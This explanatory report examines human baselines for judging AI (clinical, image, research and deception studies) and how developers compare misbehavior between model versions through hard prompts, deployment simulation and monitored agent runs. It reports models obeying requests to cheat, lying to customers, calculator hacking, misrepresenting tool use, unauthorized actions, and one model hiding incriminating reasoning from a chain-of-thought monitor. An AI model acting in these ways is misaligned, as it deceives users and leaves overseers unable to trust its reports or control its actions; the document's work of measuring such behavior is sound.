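A fair comparison between professionals and models must meet the same four requirements as one between human drivers and self-driving cars. The most common difficulty is that the humans work under unfamiliar or restrictive conditions. In the studies with patient actors, primary care physicians had to consult by typing in a chat window, which is normal for a language model but was unfamiliar to them. An unknown part of the 14-point gap in diagnosis therefore comes from the use of chat. This makes the gap a poor estimate for a clinic, though it is a fair one for a text-based telehealth service.

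Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much test conditions can affect human accuracy in a simpler task, answering questions about images. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the human score in the first condition and six beat it in the second. The second condition probably still understates human ability on some questions, because participants couldn't zoom in. On one set of images with tiny details, they reached 60.6% at best, compared with a published human score of 98.95%.

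The choice of professional matters as much as the conditions. NOHARM compares AI with generalists on questions that a generalist had already sent to a specialist. That is the right comparison for a clinic that wants to help its generalists, or for a region with no specialists. A hospital that wants to replace its specialist consultation service would need to know how specialists score. Specialists might not get full marks either, since NOHARM's reviewers made small changes in 61% of the cases, to correct the specialist's recommendations or add missing details.

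Selecting the best performer on only one side also distorts a comparison. If n equally skilled people attempt a task, the best of them ranks on average at this point in the group's range of performance:

expected percentile = 100 × n ÷ (n + 1)

On average, the better of two randomly chosen people is at about the 67th percentile, and the best of ten is at about the 91st. The 2025 NOHARM comparison had a similar selection effect, because it tested 31 models and compared the top scorer with the average doctor. Part of that model's lead may be luck on those particular cases. A hospital can reduce this problem by choosing a model on one set of cases and comparing it with doctors on another.

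*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with the best human attempt at each task. It tests how well models plan and interpret experiments in AI research, using eight tasks and 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each task. A model's result is its average over six attempts, so the comparison favors the humans. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still matched the experts using less computing time, by a factor of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would presumably have a larger advantage over an average expert.

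Costs differed even more. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and Opus 5.5's cost $282. This comparison gave both sides equal computing time, which isolates the quality of the model's decisions. At equal cost, the model could have tried many more approaches.

The tasks had a clear scoring function, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four tasks, the advantage of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, over experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. The experts never attempted the versions without the scoring function, so the 0.54 figure comes from comparing a model that lacked it with people who had it. A model could do worse than the experts in that comparison and still do better than experts who also lacked the scoring function.

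### Do longer answers get better grades?

Grading for completeness may favor whichever side writes more. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, and its automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. A busy doctor may not write down routine advice that a chatbot spells out. NOHARM instructed both doctors and models to include such advice, but the researchers think both may have treated some of it as outside their job.

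Penalizing long answers hardly changed the ranking of the models, and neither did leaving out whole categories of advice, such as counseling. In the 2025 version, models that recommended more actions didn't make fewer harmful errors. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain why some models beat others. The checks are weaker evidence about the gap between models and doctors, which could still partly reflect how fully each side wrote out its plan.

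In a study of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). NOHARM's raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient, so a model could improve its safety score by recommending expensive tests with a small benefit.

In the 2025 results, models were safest when they were moderately selective about what they recommended. Prompting GPT-5, a cautious model, to recommend more made its advice safer, but the same change made the less cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash more dangerous. A fair comparison with doctors would therefore report omissions, harmful recommendations and cost separately. A health system short of money might reasonably prefer a model that misses slightly more but recommends far fewer tests.

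### What a published human score should include

A human baseline is the score of a human comparison group, and many test sets don't have one. Kang and colleagues examined reports on 101 test sets for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, readers can't tell whether the humans had a fair chance, though the omissions don't prove that a study was careless.

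Several checklists are meant to improve how human performance is reported. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring system for the quality of test sets, gives full marks on this criterion only if the designers report human performance and explain how they measured it. They should also state whether the people were average or expert. Reporting a human score without explanation earns ten points out of fifteen.

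*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, a company that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, what their results were, how their test differed from the model's, and how it got them to perform at their best. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The paper also repeats a complaint by Wei and colleagues (2025) that companies describe models as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

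In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Because higher scores on tests of dangerous knowledge are a warning sign, the comparison with experts made the risk much clearer.

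They disclosed a flaw in the comparison they had added themselves. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, Gemini had to pick one correct answer, while the experts had the harder task of identifying every correct answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. A difference that large could make a model that is worse than the experts appear better.

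A checklist can reveal such problems but can't fix them, so a company could follow every reporting rule and still compare its model with a small group of tired volunteers. The most useful items let a reader estimate which way the comparison is biased. They cover who took part, what tools they had, how long they worked and whether the people and the model answered the same questions.

### Should the comparator be a professional who uses AI?

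Many studies bar the human professionals from using AI. This keeps the comparison clean, but working without AI is becoming less common. A survey published by the American Medical Association in 2025 suggests that about two thirds of American physicians already used AI in some form. Even TasteVal's experts, who had to design and interpret experiments without AI, had an AI agent write the code.

The conclusion can depend on whether a model is compared with professionals who use it or with those who don't. In the trial of treatment and follow-up decisions in the second row of the table, 92 physicians worked either with the language model GPT-4 or with ordinary references alone. GPT-4 by itself scored eight points higher than the unassisted doctors, but less than one point higher than the assisted ones. The interval for the difference between GPT-4 and the assisted doctors ran from 9.0 points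 in the model's favor to 7.2 in the doctors' favor, so the trial did not show that GPT-4 alone was better than doctors who used it.

The difference in harm was less clear in the same trial. *Better Together* (2025), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, reports potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of the AI-assisted answers and 5.3% of the unassisted ones, with almost no difference in severe harm. If the groups were equal in size and every doctor finished all five cases, those percentages correspond to about nine and twelve answers. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the trial is better evidence that AI improved the doctors' reasoning than that it made their answers safer.

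Access to AI doesn't always improve doctors' performance. In the diagnostic trial in the table's first row, doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it, with an interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, while the model alone scored far above both groups. Bad AI advice can also make doctors worse. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Researchers had planted serious errors in some of the suggestions, and doctors who could see the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

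The other group saw suggestions without errors. An assisted professional is therefore a comparator that already contains some of the model's own mistakes.

Comparing AI only with professionals who already use it can hide its benefit. Suppose doctors alone make harmful errors in 10% of cases, and both the AI alone and doctors who use it make them in 5%. A hospital deciding whether to let the AI work alone should compare it with assisted doctors, which shows no gain in safety from removing the doctor. A health ministry that wants to know whether AI has improved care needs the comparison with unassisted doctors. Researchers would do well to keep an unassisted group for as long as they can recruit one, because the assisted group changes with every new model.

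Malpractice law may narrow the difference in error rates between AI-assisted doctors and the AI alone. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors respond by deferring to the AI, their error rate will move toward the model's, including in cases where their own judgment was better.

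### Equal rates, different errors

A doctor and a model with the same error rate may fail on different patients, which makes them more useful together than either rate suggests. Suppose each misses the diagnosis in 10% of serious cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 1% of serious cases, and a second opinion from the model catches 90% of the doctor's mistakes. If the model also misses half of the cases the doctor misses, both miss the diagnosis in 5% of serious cases, and the second opinion catches only 50% of the doctor's mistakes.

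NOHARM provides some evidence that models and doctors make different errors, because GPT-5.4 also left out some appropriate actions that the doctors had included. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when people had unlimited time. Many of these questions involved small details in large pictures, while the models' mistakes were spread over many kinds of question.

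They also measured overlap directly, by counting how often a model and the majority of people disagreed about an answer:

disagreement ratio = observed disagreements ÷ disagreements expected if the model's errors were random

A ratio of 1 means that the model's errors overlap with people's no more than they would by chance, and a lower ratio means that both tend to fail on the same questions. One image model, SigLIP, disagreed with people who had only glimpsed the pictures on about 370 questions, compared with about 430 if errors were random. That gives a ratio of 0.87, so some of its mistakes were the same as theirs. Medical studies could report this ratio alongside error rates whenever doctors and models answer the same cases.

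A model can also repeat the same error across patients. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 5% of patients, roughly at random, while a model misses it in every patient with one unusual set of symptoms, who also make up 5% of the total. The error rates are equal, but a second doctor will probably catch what the first one missed, while every hospital that uses the model will get the same wrong answer. The high correlation between variants of NOHARM's cases suggests that models repeat their failures in this way. NOHARM also found that review by a different model improved answers by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own work.

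## Is there a human baseline for deception?

Graders need only the answers to mark a doctor and a model on the same case. Deception is harder to count, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and means to mislead. *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) defines lying this way. A customer-service agent who wrongly says a refund deadline has passed may be lying or may have misread the policy.

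Researchers can ask people what they intended, but it is unclear what would count as intent in a language model. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes of the same deceptive-looking answer, including an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, and a real goal. Many tests give the model a fictional role that encourages lying, and it may respond as if writing fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger and newer models rated most scenarios in MASK, an honesty test set, as quite unconvincing. Asking them about realism may have prompted some of that doubt.

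People also hide their lies, so deception has no equivalent of police crash records. Someone who doesn't report a crash still knows that it happened and can mention it in a telephone survey, but the victim of a successful fraud often doesn't know about it. Employers' records contain only the cases they discover, and nobody knows how many they miss. A company that catches two fraudsters a year per 1,000 staff has a true rate of 4 per 1,000 if it detects half of them and 40 per 1,000 if it detects a twentieth. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which compares AI models with employees who misuse their access, notes that some human insiders hid what they were doing for decades.

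Estimates that don't depend on detection are very imprecise. Serota and colleagues cite a study of undergraduate job candidates that estimated that 28% to 75% of interviews contained actual lies. The range is wide partly because lying is hard to separate from presenting oneself favorably.

### How often people say they lie

The best-known figures on everyday lying come from diaries. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), 77 college students and 70 people from the local community recorded their social interactions and all their lies for a week. Any intentional attempt to mislead counted as a lie, except answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?". Participants were anonymous and could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one. For the students, that was roughly one lie in every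 three encounters, according to Poynter (2021).

Serota and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9% reported none, and 5.3% told half of all the lies. Without those 53 people, the average falls to about 0.87. Levine points out in *A Few Prolific Liars* that most people lie less often than the average. A chatbot that matched the average would therefore be less honest than most people, much as a car that matches the average driver, with drunk drivers included, is more dangerous than a sober driver.

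These figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and Levine (2014) defend the method by citing research in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. That suggests surveys can identify who lies more, but the correlation would be just as strong if everybody admitted to only half of their lies. The answers also vary between surveys. The British Psychological Society reports that 24.4% of a British sample said they told no lies on a typical day. That is less than half the American share, though the American survey asked about the past day.

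Even a perfect count of the lies people tell per day would be hard to compare with a model's record, because a model's lies are counted per answer or conversation. The count would also include lies to friends and family, which are weak evidence of how people treat customers.

### Cheating for a few cents

Behavioral scientists avoid self-reports by giving people a chance to cheat for money. In the classic experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell who cheated, but honest reports should average 3.5. If a share c of participants always report a six and everyone else is honest:

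average report = 3.5 × (1 − c) + 6 × c

An average of 4.0 would mean that 20% cheated. If people cheated only a little, for example by reporting a four as a five, more of them must have cheated to produce the same average.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten die rolls, and showed the die on a screen so that they could check each report. Participants could earn 35 cents by being honest, or 60 cents by always reporting a six. About 95% were honest. The share would probably have been lower with private rolls, because people tend to cheat less when the die is on a screen.

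The rate changed greatly when participants had a simple computer program report the rolls for them. About 75% chose honest reporting when they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, but about 15% chose full accuracy when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The other party matters too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. A human cheating rate is therefore a useful baseline only for a similar task with similar incentives.

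### People and models with the same instructions

Köbis and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between people and models. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models, mainly GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for following the instructions, so those who refused to cheat gave up the bonus.

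In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross, and full cheating meant declaring nothing. In all, 869 people served as human agents. The compliance rates below come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the results, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

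| Instruction | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat fully on die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Cheat fully on taxes | 26% | 61% |
| Report honestly | over 96% | over 96% |

GPT-4 was more than twice as likely as people to carry out an instruction to cheat. GPT-4 still complied with instructions written for humans, and many humans still refused instructions written for machines, so the result didn't depend on how people phrase requests to machines. In another die-roll test, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%.

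The effect on total cheating is smaller than these percentages suggest, because only 55 of the 390 people (14%) said they had told the machine to cheat fully. At the compliance rates in the table, GPT-4 would cheat fully on about 130 of every 1,000 delegated die-roll tasks. If human agents received such requests equally often, they would cheat fully on about 60.

Developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Adding a sentence to the user's message that forbade misreporting worked better than any other safeguard the researchers tried, although they considered it impractical to write one for every task. They didn't test the same warning on people. The experiment also tests only whether an agent obeys a dishonest request. It doesn't test whether the agent would start a fraud itself, and an agent might do one but not the other.

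*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares people and models in Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority must deceive the other players. The mafia were harder to identify from game transcripts when the players were models than when they were people. This suggests that models can deceive more skillfully than people, at least in text. The game doesn't measure how willing they are to deceive, because the rules require it.

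No published study appears to have put people in the scenarios behind the most alarming reports about models, such as a simulated trading job in which GPT-4 concealed insider trading. Nobody therefore knows what share of human traders would have done the same under that pressure.

### Lying rates without a human group

Most deception tests have no human participants. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no human baseline in eight of nine safety test sets. When developers publish deception rates for new models, they mainly compare them with the rates of earlier models.

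KnownLieBench, from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), is one of the more careful tests of deception. It places a model in a customer-service job where, for example, a customer is owed a refund to their card but the company would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the model must correctly answer a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it later denies this to the customer, it probably isn't doing so out of ignorance.

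The researchers tested 18 models on 64 such cases, each with three levels of customer trust. When the models had a business incentive but no instruction to lie, they lied in about a quarter of cases on average. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. With instructions to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the models lied in about 69% of cases on average, though GPT-5.5 still never did. Zero lies in 64 different cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

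We don't know how often a call-center worker would lie under the same pressure. The rate could be 5% or 60%, so we can't conclude that most of these models are less honest than a human employee. Complaint records couldn't settle the question, because they would leave out the lies customers didn't notice. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers who began suspicious caught 72% of the lies the models told without being instructed to, while trusting ones caught 32%. If real customers behave similarly, a company with more trusting customers would record fewer lies even if its staff lied just as often.

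Games can produce even higher rates. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios, for example by announcing a small catch from a shared lake and then taking more fish. But the researchers had assigned the promises, and most of the models' written reasoning didn't acknowledge breaking one, so many of these cases may not be lies by Serota and colleagues' definition. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), models declared their next attack in a game about shared resources. Some declarations were dishonest even when the models had no explicit permission to lie, and deception was more frequent when they did. The study compared the models with simple rule-following programs, so it doesn't provide a rate of bluffing for human players.

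The definition of deception can also determine the result. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) found that models playing 1,100 games of Among Us, another game of hidden roles, mostly equivocated rather than lying outright, so a count of false statements would miss much of their deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported deception in about 26% of dialogue turns, even when the models had seemingly harmless goals. They propose measuring how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, which captures misleading omissions but can also count an honest mistake as deception.

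A human group would help with some of these problems even if nobody agreed on a perfect definition. If people also broke 57% of their assigned promises, the rate would mostly reflect the incentives of the games. A human group would also make the results less dependent on the grader. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers with different grading settings, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If one grader scored both people and models without knowing which was which, an overly strict setting would raise both rates, and the ratio between them would probably change less than either rate.

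KnownLieBench would be a good starting point for a human baseline, because researchers could give call-center workers the same customer files, knowledge check and simulated customers. The researchers would have to offer a real incentive, perhaps a bonus for each refund withheld, but the workers would still know that someone was watching.

### Is human honesty the right standard?

The case for a human standard is strongest where a model would replace human workers. Suppose a company's staff knowingly deny valid refunds in 10% of cases and a model does so in 4%. Customers would be better off with the model, but a regulator that allowed no lying would reject it and leave them with the less honest staff.

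One objection to comparing single agents is that many copies of a model share the same disposition. Large frauds often need several people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If a scheme needed three agents to comply and each decided independently, the die-roll rates imply that it would succeed 7% of the time with people (0.42³) and 80% with GPT-4 (0.93³). Copies of one model may not decide independently, so the GPT-4 figure could approach 93%. Human colleagues influence one another too, so 7% is probably too low, but the gap is still much wider than the one between single agents.

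Copying also lets a developer retrain every copy of a model at once, whereas an employer has to remove prolific liars from its staff one by one. In the KnownLieBench study, training aimed at honesty significantly reduced lying under a business incentive. Retraining helps only if the developer detects the problem first.

Critics also argue that people behave honestly partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and a model faces neither. This matters less than it seems to someone choosing between the two, because the relevant comparison is between people under those sanctions and the model under monitoring and other safeguards. Fear of punishment also can't fully explain why people behaved better in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, where most human agents refused to cheat fully even though refusing cost them money. The objection is stronger when a company removes human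 staff and their legal liability without adding any control over the model.

A model that lies less often than people can still increase the total number of lies if it adds conversations instead of replacing human ones. If the model lies in 1% of conversations and people would lie in 2%, replacing a million human conversations prevents 10,000 lies, but adding three million new ones introduces 30,000. Köbis and colleagues expect easier delegation to increase total cheating for this reason, even if people are no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

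Customers may also be entitled to more honesty from a product than people expect from one another. Participants in DePaulo and colleagues' study didn't regard their everyday lies as serious, and many such lies spare somebody's feelings. That justification doesn't apply when a refund bot invents a policy to save its owner money. Comparing the bot's lying rate with the rate for human staff can show whether customers are worse off than before, but a company that knows its bot does this can hardly defend it by saying its employees lied more.

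## How is a new model's misbehavior rate compared with its predecessor's?

Deception tests rarely include people, so developers mostly compare a new model with its predecessor and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. This comparison avoids some of the problems of a human baseline because both models can do the same tasks with the same tools and grader. The result still depends on how the developer chose the tasks, and one common way of choosing them favors the new model.

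### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI tests its models on what it calls Challenging Prompts, difficult examples from real use built around cases its existing models handled badly. Failures are so rare in ordinary use that a random sample of a thousand replies would often contain none, while a test made of hard cases produces enough to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the resulting error rates don't represent average use.

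Failure rates on hard prompts can be very far from those in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model failed 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 13.7 of every 100,000 replies broke the rules on violence and 110.2 broke those on sexual content. The hard prompts therefore overstated the violence rate about 1,200 times and the sexual content rate about 60 times. They also made violence look like the more common problem, although sexual content violations were more common in ordinary conversations.

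A test built from the old model's failures also tends to bias the comparison in the new model's favor. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail on. The models are equally safe. But if a developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails 100% of the test and the new model fails 40%, so the new model looks 60% safer. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old model look 60% safer.

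Running the old model again on the same prompts makes the comparison a little fairer, because some of its original failures happened by chance and won't recur. But the test still includes all the prompts that expose weaknesses only the old model has, and few that expose weaknesses only the new model has.

OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model it released in September. One test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Attacker models had written these jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. Earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected. The card's test of factual accuracy has a similar bias because it uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error.

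A new model can still do badly despite the bias. GPT-5.1 failed more of the hard prompts than GPT-5 in eight of nine categories, but did worse in real use in only five. On violent wrongdoing, its failure rate on hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while its rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Hard prompts can show how a model behaves in difficult cases, but they are a poor guide to whether users will see more or less misbehavior.

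### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested an alternative called deployment simulation. It estimates how often a new model will misbehave by giving the model conversations people have already had with the current model.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the current model's reply and everything that followed.
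3. The new model writes its own reply.
4. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Another language model, the grader, then follows fixed instructions to label each reply for every known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare those rates with the forecast.

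The random sample solves the selection problem because it doesn't favor either model's failures. But the conversations still reflect what people asked the old model and how it answered, so the forecast may be wrong if users ask the new model for different things. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, although simulating several didn't clearly improve the estimates in preliminary tests.

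They applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so even the "real" rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

### Why both models write new replies

A simulation never reproduces the real product exactly. A search tool may return different results, for example, or the software may pass messages to the model in a slightly different way. Suppose these differences multiply the measured rate of some misbehavior by a factor k:

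simulated rate = k × real rate

If the developer compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate, k distorts the result. If it simulates both models, k cancels out:

(k × new rate) ÷ (k × old rate) = new rate ÷ old rate

GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 harassing replies per 100,000 in real use but 37.6 in simulation. Its successor, GPT-5.4, produced 36.5 in simulation. Comparing that with GPT-5.2's real rate would predict a 35% fall, nearly all of it caused by the switch from real use to simulation, while comparing the two simulated rates predicts a 3% fall. The real rate then rose by 13%, so the second prediction was wrong too, but by much less.

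OpenAI's system cards now compare a new model's misbehavior rate in simulation with its predecessor's rate in simulation. But errors introduced by the simulation cancel out only if they affect both models equally. For example, a simulated tool that fails in an odd way might lead one model to invent a result and the other to report the problem.

### How good the forecasts are

Williams and colleagues could compare simulation with hard prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and hard prompts in seven (54%).

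Much of that gap comes from one category, extremism. None of the models failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so they couldn't predict a change, and the researchers counted all three ties as misses. Without extremism, simulation is right in nine of ten cases and hard prompts in seven. Simulation still looks better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

The researchers also compared their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was with the predecessor. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse, so it showed no overall gain. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had the smaller error for eight. Developers most need to foresee these larger changes, but nobody knows before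 release which rates will change that much.

| Replies flagged per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most accurate forecast in the table is for lying about tools, where the real rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of it. The least accurate is for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose about threefold, to 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

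Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues calculate that, without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts above come from an improved version of the simulation, which they registered in April 2026, after the release but before they had looked at the real rates. This protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit those rates, though it isn't quite the same as making them before the release.

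*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. That error is small when a behavior becomes ten times as common, but it could hide a 30% rise. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it may miss a rare catastrophic failure.

Checking these forecasts after release makes them more credible than an ordinary test score, but OpenAI hasn't always been able to do this. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to fairly validate its published forecasts for GPT-5.5.

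Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting estimates for three recent models were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The estimates were much less accurate for misbehavior involving tool use and long tasks, which are scarce in those older chats.

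### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acts more as its developers intend. Part of the evidence was a simulation in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did.

The simulation used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Both models continued each task from the same point. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, because an unreleased model could do damage with real tools. A monitor graded each model's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

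Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. The formula used earlier for rare events gives:

ratio = 34 ÷ 73 = 0.47

interval = 0.47 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)) = 0.31 to 0.70

Astra's count is lower by 39 flags, or about 72 per 100,000 tasks. This is a reduction of 53%, with an interval from about 30% to 69%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true reduction could plausibly be as small as one third or as large as two thirds.

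The calculation assumes the flags are independent. If several came from the same project or the same kind of request, the true interval is wider. A paired analysis might narrow the interval, as in the medical comparisons, because both models did the same tasks.

Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, finding no such flags in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000, even if the monitor misses nothing.

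Less serious flags fell by a smaller proportion, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. The size of the improvement also depended on the instructions the models received. In a separate test that used realistic workplace software, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, a reduction of 82%. When both had a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a reduction of a little over 60%. The second comparison is more relevant to users because they get that policy by default.

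The monitor is a larger source of uncertainty. It judges misbehavior partly from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so Astra's misbehavior may be underreported. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions, the two models' true rates would be equal only if it caught 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for deleted files or disabled security systems, which are visible in the actions themselves. It is more plausible for subtle deception, where the monitor depends on the model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake.

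### A different predecessor could change the result

Sol was an unusually easy model to improve on. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's internal coding work, with increases of similar size in simulation and real use. Before its release, GPT-5.5 had appeared more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Astra's rate relative to GPT-5.5 would be the product of two ratios:

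Astra ÷ GPT-5.5 = (Astra ÷ Sol) × (Sol ÷ GPT-5.5)

If Sol's rate was 1.5 times GPT-5.5's, Astra's rate would be 30% lower than GPT-5.5's. If Sol's was three times as high, Astra's would be 40% higher. Astra and GPT-5.5 would have equal rates if Sol's was about 2.1 times GPT-5.5's. This calculation is valid only if both ratios come from the same tasks and definitions. OpenAI used different tasks for the two comparisons, and between them it increased the misbehavior categories it tracks in coding from six to eleven. The 34 and 73 flags therefore can't show whether Astra is safer than GPT-5.5. OpenAI could find out by running GPT-5.5 on the same 54,218 tasks, which would also guard against a gradual rise in risk from one model to the next.

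The comparison depends on how the model is used as well as on which predecessor is chosen. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol produced about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. Someone who used Sol only as a chatbot might reasonably have considered it an improvement, but a programmer who gave it long tasks had more reason to worry.

### When the model recognizes a test

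Even when two models do identical tasks, one may recognize more often than the other that it is being tested. Such recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it makes the comparison unfair if that model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking.

Replayed conversations were meant to reduce the problem of models recognizing tests, and in ordinary chat they seem to. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, and it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of each traditional test set, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

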